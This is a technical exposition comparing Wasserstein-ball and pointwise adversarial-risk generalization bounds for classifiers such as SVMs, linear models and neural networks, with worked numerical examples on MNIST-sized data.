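A pointwise attack of size $\varepsilon$ is a Wasserstein perturbation of infinite order. Bounds for Wasserstein balls therefore also apply to ordinary adversarial attacks, though they can be much looser than necessary. Here the attacker cannot change labels, so the distance $d$ between examples with different labels is infinite unless stated otherwise.

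### The distance of infinite order

For finite $p$, the Wasserstein distance averages the $p$-th power of the distance moved. As $p$ grows, the longest moves dominate the average, and the limit is

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\text{couplings}}\operatorname{ess\,sup} d(Z,Z').$$

The essential supremum is the smallest number that $d(Z,Z')$ exceeds with probability zero. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) cites a proof that, in $\mathbb{R}^d$, some coupling attains the infimum. So $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$ holds exactly when some transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ moves no mass farther than $\varepsilon$.

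The robust risk over this ball equals the pointwise adversarial risk:

$$R_{\varepsilon,\infty}(P,f)=\mathbf{E}_P\Big[\sup_{d(Z,z')\le\varepsilon}f(z')\Big].$$

The left side is no larger than the right because any $Q$ in the ball has a coupling $(Z, Z')$, with $Z'$ distributed as $Q$, whose moves are at most $\varepsilon$. Then $f(Z')$ is at most the supremum of $f$ over the points within $\varepsilon$ of $Z$, and taking expectations gives the inequality. For the other direction, fix $\eta>0$ and choose for each $z$ a point $T(z)$ within $\varepsilon$ of $z$ whose loss is within $\eta$ of the supremum. The distribution of $T(Z)$ lies in the ball, and its risk is at least the right side minus $\eta$. Letting $\eta$ go to 0 completes the proof.

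### Measurability and the boundary

For a general $P$, the supremum inside the expectation and the map $T$ must both be measurable functions of $z$. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, show that this can fail, because some Borel sets stop being Borel when one adds every point within $\varepsilon$ of them. The enlarged set is still measurable if $P$ is extended to assign probability zero to every subset of a null set. With this convention, the equality holds for every Borel-measurable loss. If the loss is also upper semicontinuous on $\mathbb{R}^d$, a single map attains the worst case, so the attacker never needs to split the mass at a point. Measurability is not a problem for a finite sample.

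Definitions of adversarial risk can disagree about points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from the error region. Let $P$ put all its mass at 0 on the real line, let $\varepsilon=1$, and let the loss be 1 for $z>1$ and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can reach $z=1$ but nothing beyond it, so the pointwise risk is 0. Some definitions count an example as vulnerable whenever its distance to the error region is at most $\varepsilon$, which gives a risk of 1 here. Pydi and Jog prove that the two definitions agree when the data in each class have a density on $\mathbb{R}^d$, because the points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from a set have zero volume. The empirical distribution of a sample has no density, so the definitions can disagree on it.

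Lemma 3 of Chu shows that the robust risk of infinite order on a sample lies between the pointwise risks at $\varepsilon$ and at $\varepsilon+\alpha$, for any $\alpha>0$. In the example these two risks are 0 and 1. The proof uses the slack $\alpha$ because it does not assume that a coupling attains the infimum, but on a finite sample some coupling always does. To see this, we can take couplings whose longest moves approach $\varepsilon$. Each coupling divides the mass at every destination among the $n$ examples, and the shares lie between 0 and 1, so a limit of these divisions exists. In the limit no mass moves farther than $\varepsilon$, so the robust risk equals the pointwise risk at $\varepsilon$.

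### A lower order gives a larger risk

For any coupling and any $p\le p'$,

$$\big(\mathbf{E}\,d(Z,Z')^p\big)^{1/p}\le\big(\mathbf{E}\,d(Z,Z')^{p'}\big)^{1/p'}\le\operatorname{ess\,sup}d(Z,Z').$$

A distribution within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ at order $p'$ is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ at order $p$. The ball shrinks as the order rises, and the robust risk can only fall:

$$R_{\varepsilon,1}(P,f)\ge R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,f)\ge R_{\varepsilon,p'}(P,f)\ge R_{\varepsilon,\infty}(P,f).$$

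Any upper bound on the Wasserstein robust risk at radius $\varepsilon$ is thus an upper bound on the pointwise risk for attacks of size $\varepsilon$.

How much larger the finite-order risk is depends on what the adversary gains from long moves. Let $\Delta(z,t)$ be the largest increase in loss available within distance $t$ of $z$. Chu proves that

$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(P_n,f)-R(P_n,f)\ge\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{t\ge\varepsilon}\Big(\frac\varepsilon t\Big)^p\Delta(Z_i,t).$$

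The adversary moves a fraction $(\varepsilon/t)^p$ of an example's mass a distance $t$. At $t=\varepsilon$ the whole example moves, and the gain equals that of a pointwise attack. A longer move gains more only if the loss increases faster than $t^p$ beyond $\varepsilon$, and this condition gets stricter as $p$ rises.

The adversary can also divide the budget unevenly between examples. Take the quadratic loss $f(z)=z^2$ on the real line, with half the data at 0 and half at $\sqrt2$, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$. The ordinary risk is 1. A pointwise attack raises it to about 1.15, while a Wasserstein adversary with $p=2$ uses the whole budget on the points at $\sqrt2$ and raises it to 1.21.

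On a closed and bounded region, the finite-order risks of an upper semicontinuous loss converge to the pointwise risk as $p\to\infty$. The worst distributions for each order have a limit that lies within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ at every order. Upper semicontinuity is necessary. For the loss that jumps just after $z=1$, an adversary of order $p$ can move a mass of $(1+\eta)^{-p}$ from 0 to $1+\eta$. As $\eta$ shrinks, this mass approaches 1, so the robust risk is 1 at every finite $p$, while the pointwise risk is 0.

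### Why the finite-order bound has no useful limit

Given this convergence, one might try to bound the pointwise risk by letting $p$ go to infinity in Lee and Raginsky's Theorem 2. Its term for the dual variable is

$$\frac{48\,L\,\mathrm{diam}^p}{\sqrt n\,\rho^{p-1}}=\frac{48\,L\rho}{\sqrt n}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{diam}}\rho\Big)^p,$$

which diverges whenever the radius is smaller than the diameter. In the earlier example with $L=\mathrm{diam}=1$, $\rho=0.1$ and 10,000 examples, it reaches 480 million at $p=10$.

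The cause is again the cover of the dual variable, which allows for moves across the whole space even when the penalty rules them out. Measuring the price in different units removes the problem. Write the penalty as $\lambda'(d/\rho)^p$ with $\lambda'=\lambda\rho^p$, so that the budget is 1 at every order. The Lipschitz argument gives $\hat\lambda\rho^p\le L\rho$, which means that the optimal $\lambda'$ never exceeds $L\rho$, whatever $p$ is. Lee and Raginsky's union bound over the dual variable, applied to multiples of $M/\sqrt n$ in the new units, then replaces the diverging term by

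$$\frac M{\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log\!\big(1+\sqrt n\,L\rho/M\big)}n}.$$

In the same example with $M=1$, this is about 0.025 at every order. The limit now exists, but the argument is indirect because an exact pointwise attack has no dual variable to cover.

### Moving each example to its worst neighbour

Tu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2019) instead bound the pointwise risk by the robust risk of order 1, then apply the covering argument to the robust risk. Their attacker may replace $x$ by any point of $N(x)=\{x+v:v\in B\}$, where $B$ is a fixed set of allowed perturbations and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the largest one.

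For a given hypothesis, let $T(x,y)=(x^*,y)$, where $x^*$ is a point of $N(x)$ with the largest loss. If $Z$ has distribution $P$, let $P'$ be the distribution of $T(Z)$. The ordinary risk on $P'$ then equals the pointwise risk on $P$. Pairing $Z$ with $T(Z)$ gives a coupling that moves no point farther than $\varepsilon$, so $W_p(P,P')\le\varepsilon$ for every $p$. Although $T$ depends on the hypothesis, and hence on the training data, the Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P$ always contains $P'$, so the worst-case risk over the ball is at least the pointwise risk for every hypothesis. The argument requires that $x^*$ exist and that $T$ be measurable. Pydi and Jog's result for upper semicontinuous losses guarantees both when $N(x)$ is a closed ball in $\mathbb{R}^d$.

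With $p=1$ and the report's entropy integral, the resulting theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in F$ satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbf{E}_P\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}f(x',y)\Big]\le{}&\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nf(Z_i)+\min_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\psi_f(\lambda)\big\}\\&+\frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{12\sqrt\pi\,\Lambda_\varepsilon\,\mathrm{diam}}{\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.\end{aligned}$$

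Here $\psi_f(\lambda)$ is the average of $\varphi_{\lambda,f}(Z_i)-f(Z_i)$, the adversary's gain after the transport penalty. By duality, the robust risk of order 1 on the sample is the average training loss plus the minimum over $\lambda$. The entropy term accounts for the losses, and the term with $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ accounts for the dual variable. $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ is the length of an interval that contains the optimal $\lambda$ for every loss and every sample. It is at most $M/\varepsilon$, and at most $L$ if the losses are $L$-Lipschitz. The last term accounts for random variation between samples.

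A simpler version replaces the minimum by $\lambda_f^+\varepsilon$, where

$$\lambda_f^+=\max_i\sup_{z'\ne Z_i}\frac{\max\{0,f(z')-f(Z_i)\}}{d(Z_i,z')}.$$

$\lambda_f^+$ is the largest average rate at which the loss increases from any training example to any other point. At this value, moving an example never increases the loss by more than the penalty for the move, so $\psi_f(\lambda_f^+)=0$.

### Support vector machines and neural networks

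A support vector machine predicts with a linear function $w\cdot x$ and pays the hinge loss $\max\{0,1-y\,w\cdot x\}$. For inputs of length at most $r_0$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, weights of length at most $b$ and labels $\pm1$, Tu and colleagues bound the pointwise risk by

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nf(Z_i)+\lambda_f^+\varepsilon+\frac{144\,br_0\sqrt d}{\sqrt n}+\frac{12\sqrt\pi\,\Lambda_\varepsilon(2r_0+1)}{\sqrt n}+(1+br_0)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

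The factor $2r_0+1$ is the diameter, because their distance adds 1 for a change of label. They also show that $\lambda_f^+$ is at most the larger of $\|w\|_2$ and $\max_i 2y_i\,w\cdot x_i$.

For MNIST-sized data, with 784 pixels, 60,000 examples and $b=r_0=1$, the entropy term is about 16.5, although the hinge loss cannot exceed 2. The dual-variable term is at most about 0.5. The earlier covering computation for a ball of parameters reduces the constant from 144 to 72, but the entropy term still falls below 2 only after about a million examples.

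The neural-network bound uses the ramp loss. This loss is 0 when the correct class outscores every other class by at least $\gamma$, 1 when another class scores at least as high, and linear in between. Suppose the network has $K$ layers, the $i$-th activation function is $a_i$-Lipschitz and is 0 at 0, and the $i$-th weight matrix has spectral norm at most $s_i$ and Frobenius norm at most $b_i$. The spectral norm is the most a matrix can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm is the root of the sum of its squared entries. The entropy term becomes

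$$\frac{288\,r_0W}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^Ka_is_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^K\sqrt{b_i/s_i}\Big)^2,$$

where $W$ is the largest layer width, counting the input layer. The other terms have the same form as before, with $M=1$.

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm. In the most favourable case of two layers with all the norms, $a_i$, $r_0$ and $\gamma$ equal to 1, the entropy term for MNIST is still about 3,700. Reducing it to 1, the largest possible loss, would take more than 800 billion images.

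### Distributions that no pointwise attacker can produce

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be loose because it takes the worst case over the whole ball. The ball of order 1 contains distributions that a pointwise attacker cannot produce, including ones with changed labels and ones in which a little mass has moved very far.

The quantity $2y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ in the support vector machine bound comes from changed labels. Suppose $\|w\|_2=1$, the inputs fill a ball of radius 5, and every training example lies at $5w$ with label 1 or at $-5w$ with label $-1$. Every example is then classified correctly with margin 5, and a pointwise attack with $\varepsilon=0.5$ leaves every hinge loss at 0. If changing a label counts as a distance of 1, a Wasserstein adversary with the same $\varepsilon$ can flip half the labels, and each flip raises the loss from 0 to 6.

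| Adversary with $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Hinge risk on the sample |
|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0 |
| Order 1, labels fixed | 0.3 |
| Order 1, label change costs 1 | 3 |
| Estimate from the bound on $\lambda_f^+$ | 5 |

This penalty grows as a support vector machine classifies its training data more confidently. Assigning an infinite cost to label changes avoids the penalty, and the covering argument still works because only moves of finite cost enter the penalized loss. The bound on $\lambda_f^+$ then drops to $\|w\|_2$ and the diameter to $2r_0$. Label changes matter less for the neural network because the ramp loss never exceeds 1, so a flip contributes at most 1 to $\lambda_f^+$.

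With labels fixed, the remaining 0.3 in the table comes from moving 5% of the mass from one end of the ball to the other, a distance of 10. For an $L$-Lipschitz loss, the robust risk of order 1 exceeds the ordinary risk by at most $L\varepsilon$, so it exceeds the pointwise risk, which is at least as large as the ordinary risk, by at most $L\varepsilon$ too. The gap between the robust and pointwise risks is zero for a linear loss on the whole of $\mathbb{R}^d$, because a unit of movement can raise the loss by the same amount from any point. For a loss that jumps, the gap can be almost as large as $M$, for instance when all the data lie just over $\varepsilon$ from a region of loss $M$. In the two-hypothesis example the risks at the same radius were 0 and 5, and the two criteria selected different hypotheses.

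This excess does not shrink as the sample grows. The theorem compares the pointwise risk on $P$ with a Wasserstein risk on the sample, whereas adversarial training minimizes the pointwise risk on the sample. It therefore does not show that the gap between training and test performance under attack closes. Covering numbers can show this without the reduction to Wasserstein risk. Replacing $f$ by $g$ changes the largest loss within $\varepsilon$ of a point by at most $\|f-g\|_\infty$, so a cover of $F$ also gives a cover of the pointwise adversarial losses.

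### Central limit theorems for the best achievable risk

The bounds so far are upper limits that hold with high probability. In September 2026, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, used the transport view to find a limiting distribution instead. They study the smallest risk that any classifier can achieve against the adversary. A classifier $h$ assigns a probability $h_y(x)$ to each label, its loss is $1-h_y(x)$, and the adversary pays for transport:

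$$A(P)=\inf_h\sup_Q\big\{\mathbf{E}_Q[1-h_Y(X)]-\mathrm{cost}(P,Q)\big\}.$$

Labels stay fixed, and a typical cost for moving $x$ to $x'$ is $(\|x-x'\|_2/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$. Using this cost is the same as training with a fixed transport penalty $\lambda=\varepsilon^{-p}$, except that the hypothesis class contains every measurable classifier.

They exclude the exact pointwise cost, which is zero up to $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it, because the best achievable risk can then jump when the data barely change. Their example has three equally likely classes in the plane, each a single point, at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, with $\varepsilon=1$ in the $\ell_1$ norm. The attacker can move all three points to the origin, so the classifier can only guess, with a risk of $2/3$. If the third point is shifted even slightly to the left, the attacker can no longer make it coincide with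 either of the others, and the risk drops to $1/3$.

For smooth, strictly convex costs that grow faster than distance, the main theorem is

$$\sqrt n\,\big(A(P_n)-\mathbf{E}[A(P_n)]\big)\to\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

If the dual problem has a unique solution, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the penalized loss of the best classifier on $P$. To first order, $A(P_n)$ therefore varies between samples as if the classifier were fixed, even though the best classifier changes with the sample. The proof replaces one example at a time and shows that the change in the best classifier contributes a vanishing share of the variance. Since the penalized loss lies between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is at most $1/2$, so the limiting standard deviation for 10,000 examples is at most 0.005 in any dimension.

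The theorem is centred on the average of $A(P_n)$, which can be far below $A(P)$. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit cube in 784 dimensions and each label is 1 with probability 0.6, independently of the input. No classifier has a risk below 0.4. With 60,000 examples, $\varepsilon=1$ and $p=2$, confusing two examples with different labels is worth the transport cost only if they are less than $\sqrt2$ apart, but typical distances are about 11. $A(P_n)$ is therefore 0 on practically every sample, and a narrow confidence interval around it would be badly misleading.

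Kim and Kwon remove this bias by adding noise with a smooth density, such as a Gaussian, to the inputs in both $P$ and $P_n$. A second central limit theorem then compares the sample and true values of the noisy problem instead of the original one.

Both theorems need a unique dual solution. The paper proves uniqueness for two classes whose inputs have densities with connected supports, except when the optimal attack pairs all the mass of one class with all the mass of the other. In that case, adding a constant to the solution for one class and subtracting it from the solution for the other preserves optimality. This shift does not change the variance in ordinary optimal transport with two independent samples, but it does here because each example carries a random label.

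The same methods bound the excess risk of the classifier trained on the sample by a multiple of $W_1(P_n,P)$. In $d\ge3$ dimensions the expected bound is of order $n^{-1/d}$, the same slow rate as for balls large enough to contain $P$. The multiple depends on how steep the transport cost is. For the cost $(\|x-x'\|_2/\varepsilon)^p$, the sharpest constant this argument gives grows like $p/\varepsilon$, so this bound also diverges as the cost approaches that of an exact pointwise attack.

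## Wasserstein and pointwise bounds compared by budget and hypothesis class

Bounding the risk under a pointwise attack through a Wasserstein ball adds an excess that remains however much data is used. Direct bounds avoid this excess by treating the worst loss within $\varepsilon$ of an example as the loss function and measuring the complexity of the resulting class. On one linear classifier, the published direct bound is about 900 times smaller than the covering-number bound for the Wasserstein risk. Nearly all of that factor comes from how the covering-number bound is proved, rather than from the difference between the two adversaries.

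### Direct bounds for linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives an example the score $y\,w\cdot x$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The strongest attack of size $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_r$ norm lowers this score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r'}$, where $1/r+1/r'=1$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, this norm is $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Yin and colleagues use this formula to bound the Rademacher complexity of the attacked scores for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri extend the result to every $r\ge1$. Suppose the weights satisfy $\|w\|_s\le b$. Write $\mathfrak R_S$ for the complexity of the ordinary scores on the observed sample and $\widetilde{\mathfrak R}_S$ for that of the attacked scores. Then

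$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak R_S,\ \frac{\varepsilon b\,\kappa}{2\sqrt{2n}}\Big\}\le\widetilde{\mathfrak R}_S\le\mathfrak R_S+\frac{\varepsilon b\,\kappa}{2\sqrt n},\qquad\kappa=\max\{d^{\,1-1/r-1/s},1\}.$$

The product $b\kappa$ is the largest value of $\|w\|_{r'}$ in the class. If $1/r+1/s\ge1$, then $\kappa=1$ and the attack term does not depend on the input dimension $d$. With an $\ell_\infty$ attack and a bound on the Euclidean norm of $w$, $\kappa=\sqrt d$, and the lower bound shows that the complexity itself grows this way.

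To get from scores to losses, apply the ramp loss with margin $\gamma$ to the score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class then has a pointwise adversarial risk on $P$ of at most its value on the sample plus

$$\frac2\gamma\,\widetilde{\mathfrak R}_S+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Both papers recommend limiting $\|w\|_1$ against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, since $s=1$ gives $\kappa=1$. How much this helps depends on how the classifier spreads its weight. With 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and 60,000 examples, the ordinary complexity is at most $0.0157\,b$ if $\|w\|_1\le b$ and at most $0.114\,b$ if $\|w\|_2\le b$. A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over $k$ pixels has $\|w\|_1=\sqrt k$, so the smallest $\ell_1$ class containing it has a lower ordinary bound than the Euclidean class only if $k$ is at most about 53. An $\ell_1$ ball containing every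 vector of Euclidean length 1 needs $b=28$, which gives a bound of 0.44, compared with 0.114 for the Euclidean class.

### Measuring the class on the sample

The direct bound uses the attacked losses only at the training examples, while Lee and Raginsky compare losses over the whole example space, through the covering numbers in $C(F)$. This is the main structural difference between the two kinds of bound, though it is easy to overstate.

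Even for a pointwise attack, the complexity of the original losses on the sample is not enough to bound the gap between the adversarial risk on the sample and on $P$. In the earlier column example, the losses take the values 0 and 1 and differ only at the high points, 0.01 above the data, so their complexity on the sample is 0. An attack with $\varepsilon=0.01$ reaches the high points, so the loss that is 0 above every training example and 1 at the other high points has an adversarial risk of 0 on the sample and at least $1/2$ on $P$. Direct bounds remain valid because they use the complexity of the attacked losses, which is $1/2$ on the sample if the training examples lie in different columns.

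One could measure the penalized losses on the sample in the same way. With $p=1$ and $\lambda=50$, moving up by 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.5, so the penalized loss at a low point is 0.5 or 0, depending on the pattern, and the class has complexity $1/4$. Duality therefore does not require the supremum norm. Lee and Raginsky use it partly for convenience, because their joint cover works without computing the penalized losses.

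The convenience has a price when the losses have a simple form. For a linear classifier with ramp loss, the penalized losses can be computed exactly. Let $p=1$ and $\gamma=1$, keep labels fixed, and allow inputs to move anywhere in $\mathbb R^d$. Write $f_w$ for the ramp loss of the weight vector $w$ and $v=y\,w\cdot x$ for the score. Lowering the score by $t$ requires a move of length $t/\|w\|_{r'}$, so with $a=\lambda/\|w\|_{r'}$ the penalized loss is

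$$\varphi_{\lambda,f_w}(x,y)=\sup_{t\ge0}\big\{f(v-t)-a\,t\big\},$$

where $f(v)=\min\{1,\max\{0,1-v\}\}$. If $a\ge1$, no move gains more than it costs, so the penalized loss is the ordinary loss. If $a<1$ and the score is positive, the adversary should either stay put or lower the score all the way to 0. The better of these choices gives $\max\{0,1-av\}$, which is the ordinary ramp loss at the score $av$. Hence

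$$\varphi_{\lambda,f_w}=f_{a'w},\qquad a'=\min\{a,1\}.$$

The penalized loss of a weight vector is the ordinary loss of a shorter vector, which also satisfies the norm limit, so every penalized loss belongs to $F$. By the duality argument used for Theorem 2, the largest gap between Wasserstein robust risks is therefore no larger than the largest gap between ordinary risks. For this class, the bound on the Wasserstein gap has no extra term for $\lambda$ or for the attack.

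This calculation depends on the linear scores and on the order $p=1$. It also lets the adversary move pixel values outside $[0,1]$, which can only raise the robust risk. The result is consistent with the column example, since linear functions are the exception noted there.

### 784 pixels and 60,000 examples

We compare the bounds numerically on a two-class problem with the dimensions of the MNIST training set, which has 60,000 examples with 784 inputs each. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, the weights satisfy $\|w\|_2\le1$, the loss is a ramp loss with margin 1, and the $\ell_\infty$ attack has size 0.1.

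An input has Euclidean length at most $\sqrt{784}=28$, so the ordinary complexity is at most $28/\sqrt{60{,}000}\approx0.114$. The attack term is $0.1\times28/(2\sqrt{60{,}000})\approx0.0057$. Yin and colleagues' version, as Chu quotes it, lacks the factor of 2 in the denominator and gives 0.011. The smaller figure is correct because the class contains $w=0$, which no attack affects, so only samples whose random signs have a negative average contribute to the attack term. Symmetrization doubles the sum of the two complexities to 0.24, and the confidence term at 95% adds 0.017, for a total of about 0.26.

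For the Wasserstein bound, the loss changes by at most 28 times the change in $w$, so $D=28$. The earlier estimate for a ball of parameters gives $C(F)\le1.5\times28\times28=1176$, and the first term of Theorem 2 is $48\times1176/\sqrt{60{,}000}\approx230$. If we measure distance by the largest change in any pixel, the loss is 28-Lipschitz in the input and the diameter is 1. The term for $\lambda$ is $48\times28/\sqrt{60{,}000}\approx5.5$ for $p=1$, and 55 for $p=2$ with $\rho=0.1$. Euclidean distance also gives 5.5 for $p=1$, because the Lipschitz constant falls to 1 and the diameter rises to 28.

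This calculation takes the diameter to be the largest distance between two inputs, ignoring labels. Theorem 2 requires a bounded example space, so it does not apply as stated if label changes have infinite transport cost, which puts examples with different labels infinitely far apart. Its proof still works with the input diameter, as with the support vector machine bound, because only moves of finite cost enter the penalized loss. If changing a label instead adds 1 to the distance, the diameter is 2 and the term for $\lambda$ doubles to 11.

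Much of the first term's value of 230 comes from integrating over scales at which one ball already covers the class. Ramp losses lie between 0 and 1, so the integral can stop at $1/2$, which reduces the term to about 6.8. The robust risk is also at most 1, so $\hat\lambda\le1/\rho=10$, and the second term falls from 5.5 to 2.0. The two terms then sum to about 8.8, still far above the maximum loss of 1.

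Replacing chaining with a single cover removes most of the rest. The single-cover argument was derived earlier for a fixed transport penalty. The version that holds for all $\lambda$ at once gives about 0.26 at $u=0.007$, for any order $p$ and any radius.

| Argument | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Pointwise attack, direct | 0.26 |
| Wasserstein, Theorem 2 with $p=1$ | 236 |
| Same proof, integral stopped at $1/2$ and $\lambda\le10$ | 8.7 |
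| Wasserstein, single cover, any $p$ | 0.26 |
| Wasserstein, penalized losses on the sample, $p=1$ | 0.25 |

The two rows based on Theorem 2 bound the excess risk and the others bound the gap, but converting a gap bound to an excess-risk bound adds less than 0.01. If we ignore confidence terms, the direct bound falls below 1 after about 3,500 examples, and the Theorem 2 bound does so after about 3.3 billion.

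The direct bound and the single cover tie in this example partly by coincidence. The direct bound depends on the length of the inputs and the single cover on the number of weights, and here the greatest input length, 28, is the square root of the number of weights. Three changes to the example would make the two results differ.

If the images are mostly dark, with a mean squared pixel value of 0.1, the root mean square length of the inputs is 8.9 instead of 28. The direct bound uses this figure and drops to about 0.10. The cover has to allow for every input in the cube. The covering bound depends only logarithmically on the greatest input length, so even restricting the input space would barely lower it.

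A wider margin has a similar effect. With $\gamma=4$, the complexity part of the direct bound falls from 0.24 to 0.06, while the single-cover bound changes little.

Finally, suppose there are a million inputs, most of them zero, so that the greatest length is still 28. The ordinary complexity remains 0.114. The single-cover bound rises to nearly 9 because it depends on the number of weights. The $\ell_\infty$ attack term grows to 0.20, which raises the complexity part of the direct bound to 0.64. The Wasserstein bound with penalized losses on the sample stays at 0.25. However, the Wasserstein risk on the sample may be much higher than the pointwise risk at the same budget, so a smaller gap does not imply a smaller risk.

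### The product of layer norms

For neural networks, neither the attacked loss nor the penalized loss has a simple formula. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Yin and colleagues instead bound a surrogate, a computable loss that is never below the true adversarial loss. Awasthi and colleagues object that a bound on a surrogate may give little information about the adversarial loss, and they bound the complexity of that loss directly, also for one hidden layer. According to Chu, their general bound grows at least as fast as the square root of the input dimension.

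For deep networks, Chu cites a bound by Xiao and colleagues (2022). Besides the usual Lipschitz constants and weight norms, the extra complexity due to the attack carries the factor

$$\frac{(\mathrm{diam}+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{K\log K}}{\sqrt n}$$

for $K$ layers of width $h$. This factor contains the whole diameter even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, so as $\varepsilon$ shrinks the bound does not approach the ordinary one.

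The product of layer norms appears in these bounds because each layer can stretch a change in its input. If the activation functions are 1-Lipschitz and the layers have norms $s_1,\dots,s_K$, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change the output by up to $\varepsilon\,s_1s_2\cdots s_K$. In Lee and Raginsky's bound, the product appears in $L$, the Lipschitz constant that multiplies the diameter in the term for $\lambda$. It also appears in $C(F)$, because the other layers stretch the effect of a change in one layer's weights. In Tu and colleagues' bound for networks, the product multiplies the entropy term.

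A single cover depends less strongly on the norm product. For a network with $k$ weights, the log covering number is roughly $k$ times the logarithm of a quantity proportional to the norm product, so multiplying the product by 10,000 adds only about 9 per weight. The number of weights dominates instead. If the log covering number is 18 per weight, an error of 0.5 requires about 36 training examples per weight, or 3.6 million for a network with 100,000 weights.

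Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the adversarial complexity of networks under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. This bound grows explicitly with the input dimension, unlike some ordinary margin bounds, which depend only on the norms of the weights and the data. Measuring the first layer in a norm suited to $\ell_\infty$ attacks can hide this growth, because that norm may increase with the dimension. In the linear example, $\|w\|_2\le1$ allows $\|w\|_1$ to reach 28.

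### Chu's concave certificate

Chu bounds the robust risk by how much the loss can rise at each distance from the data, without assuming a Lipschitz constant. Let $\Delta^{\max}(t)$ be the largest increase in loss within distance $t$ of any training example. The least concave majorant of a function is the smallest concave function that never falls below it. If $\mathcal C$ is the least concave majorant of $c\mapsto\Delta^{\max}(c^{1/p})$, then

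$$R_{\rho,p}(P_n,f)-R(P_n,f)\le\mathcal C(\rho^p).$$

Chu calls the right side the concave certificate. In the proof, a move with transport cost $c$ raises the loss by at most $\mathcal C(c)$. Because $\mathcal C$ is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of $\mathcal C(c)$ over all moves is at most $\mathcal C$ of the average cost, and the average cost is at most $\rho^p$.

Suppose a linear classifier has $\|w\|_1=10$ and gives every training example a score of 4, again with margin 1 and distance measured by the largest pixel change. The loss stays at 0 until an input has moved 0.3 and reaches 1 at 0.4. With $p=1$, the concave majorant starts as a straight line from 0 at distance 0 to 1 at distance 0.4, so the certificate at $\rho=0.1$ is 0.25. The certificate is exact because the adversary can move a quarter of the mass a distance of 0.4. The Lipschitz bound $L\rho$ is 1.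 With $p=2$, the certificate falls to 0.0625.

The certificate is sensitive to a single unusual example. If 99 of 100 training examples have a score of 4 and one has a score of 1, moving that one by 0.1 raises its loss to 1. The certificate at $\rho=0.1$ and $p=1$ then becomes 1, while the true increase in risk is only about 0.26. The accompanying lower bound doesn't have this weakness because it averages over examples.

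For a network, Chu replaces $\Delta^{\max}$ by an "adversarial score", a concave upper bound that one can calculate layer by layer. For a layer of tanh units under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the score is $2\tanh(t/2)$, while the Lipschitz bound is $t$. The two agree to within 0.1% at $t=0.1$, but at $t=2$ the score is about 1.5 and the Lipschitz bound is 2. The score therefore improves on the Lipschitz bound mainly where earlier layers have amplified the perturbation.

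Chu tested the score on a regression task, using a small tanh network to predict travel times to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 locations. The score was tighter than the Lipschitz certificate throughout training and more stable than a gradient-based estimate, which is not a guaranteed upper bound. This supports the score as a measure of how sensitive a trained model is, but the experiment does not test whether the model generalizes.

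### Concave complexity

Chu defines the concave complexity of a hypothesis class as the largest certificate for $p=1$ over all its hypotheses. If $W_p(P_n,P)\le\rho$, no hypothesis in the class has a generalization gap above the concave complexity at radius $\rho$. This again requires a ball around $P_n$ large enough to contain $P$, so the radius has to be of order $n^{-1/d}$ in high dimensions.

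For linear functions, Chu's bound on the concave complexity is the radius times the largest $\|w\|_{r'}$ in the class, which is 28 in the 784-pixel example. If the pixels are uniform and independent, the earlier volume argument shows that a sample of 60,000 is at least 0.48 away from $P$, so the bound is at least 13. The ordinary Rademacher bound for the same class is about 0.25. Concave complexity therefore gives no information in this example, although it avoids assumptions such as bounded inputs.

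Chu also proves that attacks do not increase the concave complexity of linear functions, and argues that this describes the effect of an attack better than Rademacher complexity does. This is partly right. If the loss is linear in the score, an attack adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r'}$ to the risk on both $P$ and the sample, so the generalization gap does not change. The attack term in the Rademacher bound then comes only from inserting random signs. For a ramp loss, the effects do not cancel, because the same change in score affects the loss of some examples and not others.

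### The gap theorem, depth and width

The gap theorem compares the complexity of the losses with and without a pointwise attack. Let $\Upsilon_\varepsilon$ be the class of functions $z\mapsto\Delta(z,\varepsilon)$, the increase in loss available within $\varepsilon$ of $z$. In Chu's version, the difference between the two Rademacher complexities on the sample is at most

$$\mathfrak R_S(\Upsilon_\varepsilon)\le\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta(Z_i,\varepsilon).$$

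The left side comes from earlier work by Yin, Awasthi and their colleagues, and the right side is new. For a network, Chu bounds the right side by $\varepsilon$ times the product of the activation functions' Lipschitz constants and the layer norms. This bound has no separate factor for depth, width or the diameter of the data, and Chu concludes that it eliminates the dependence on depth and width.

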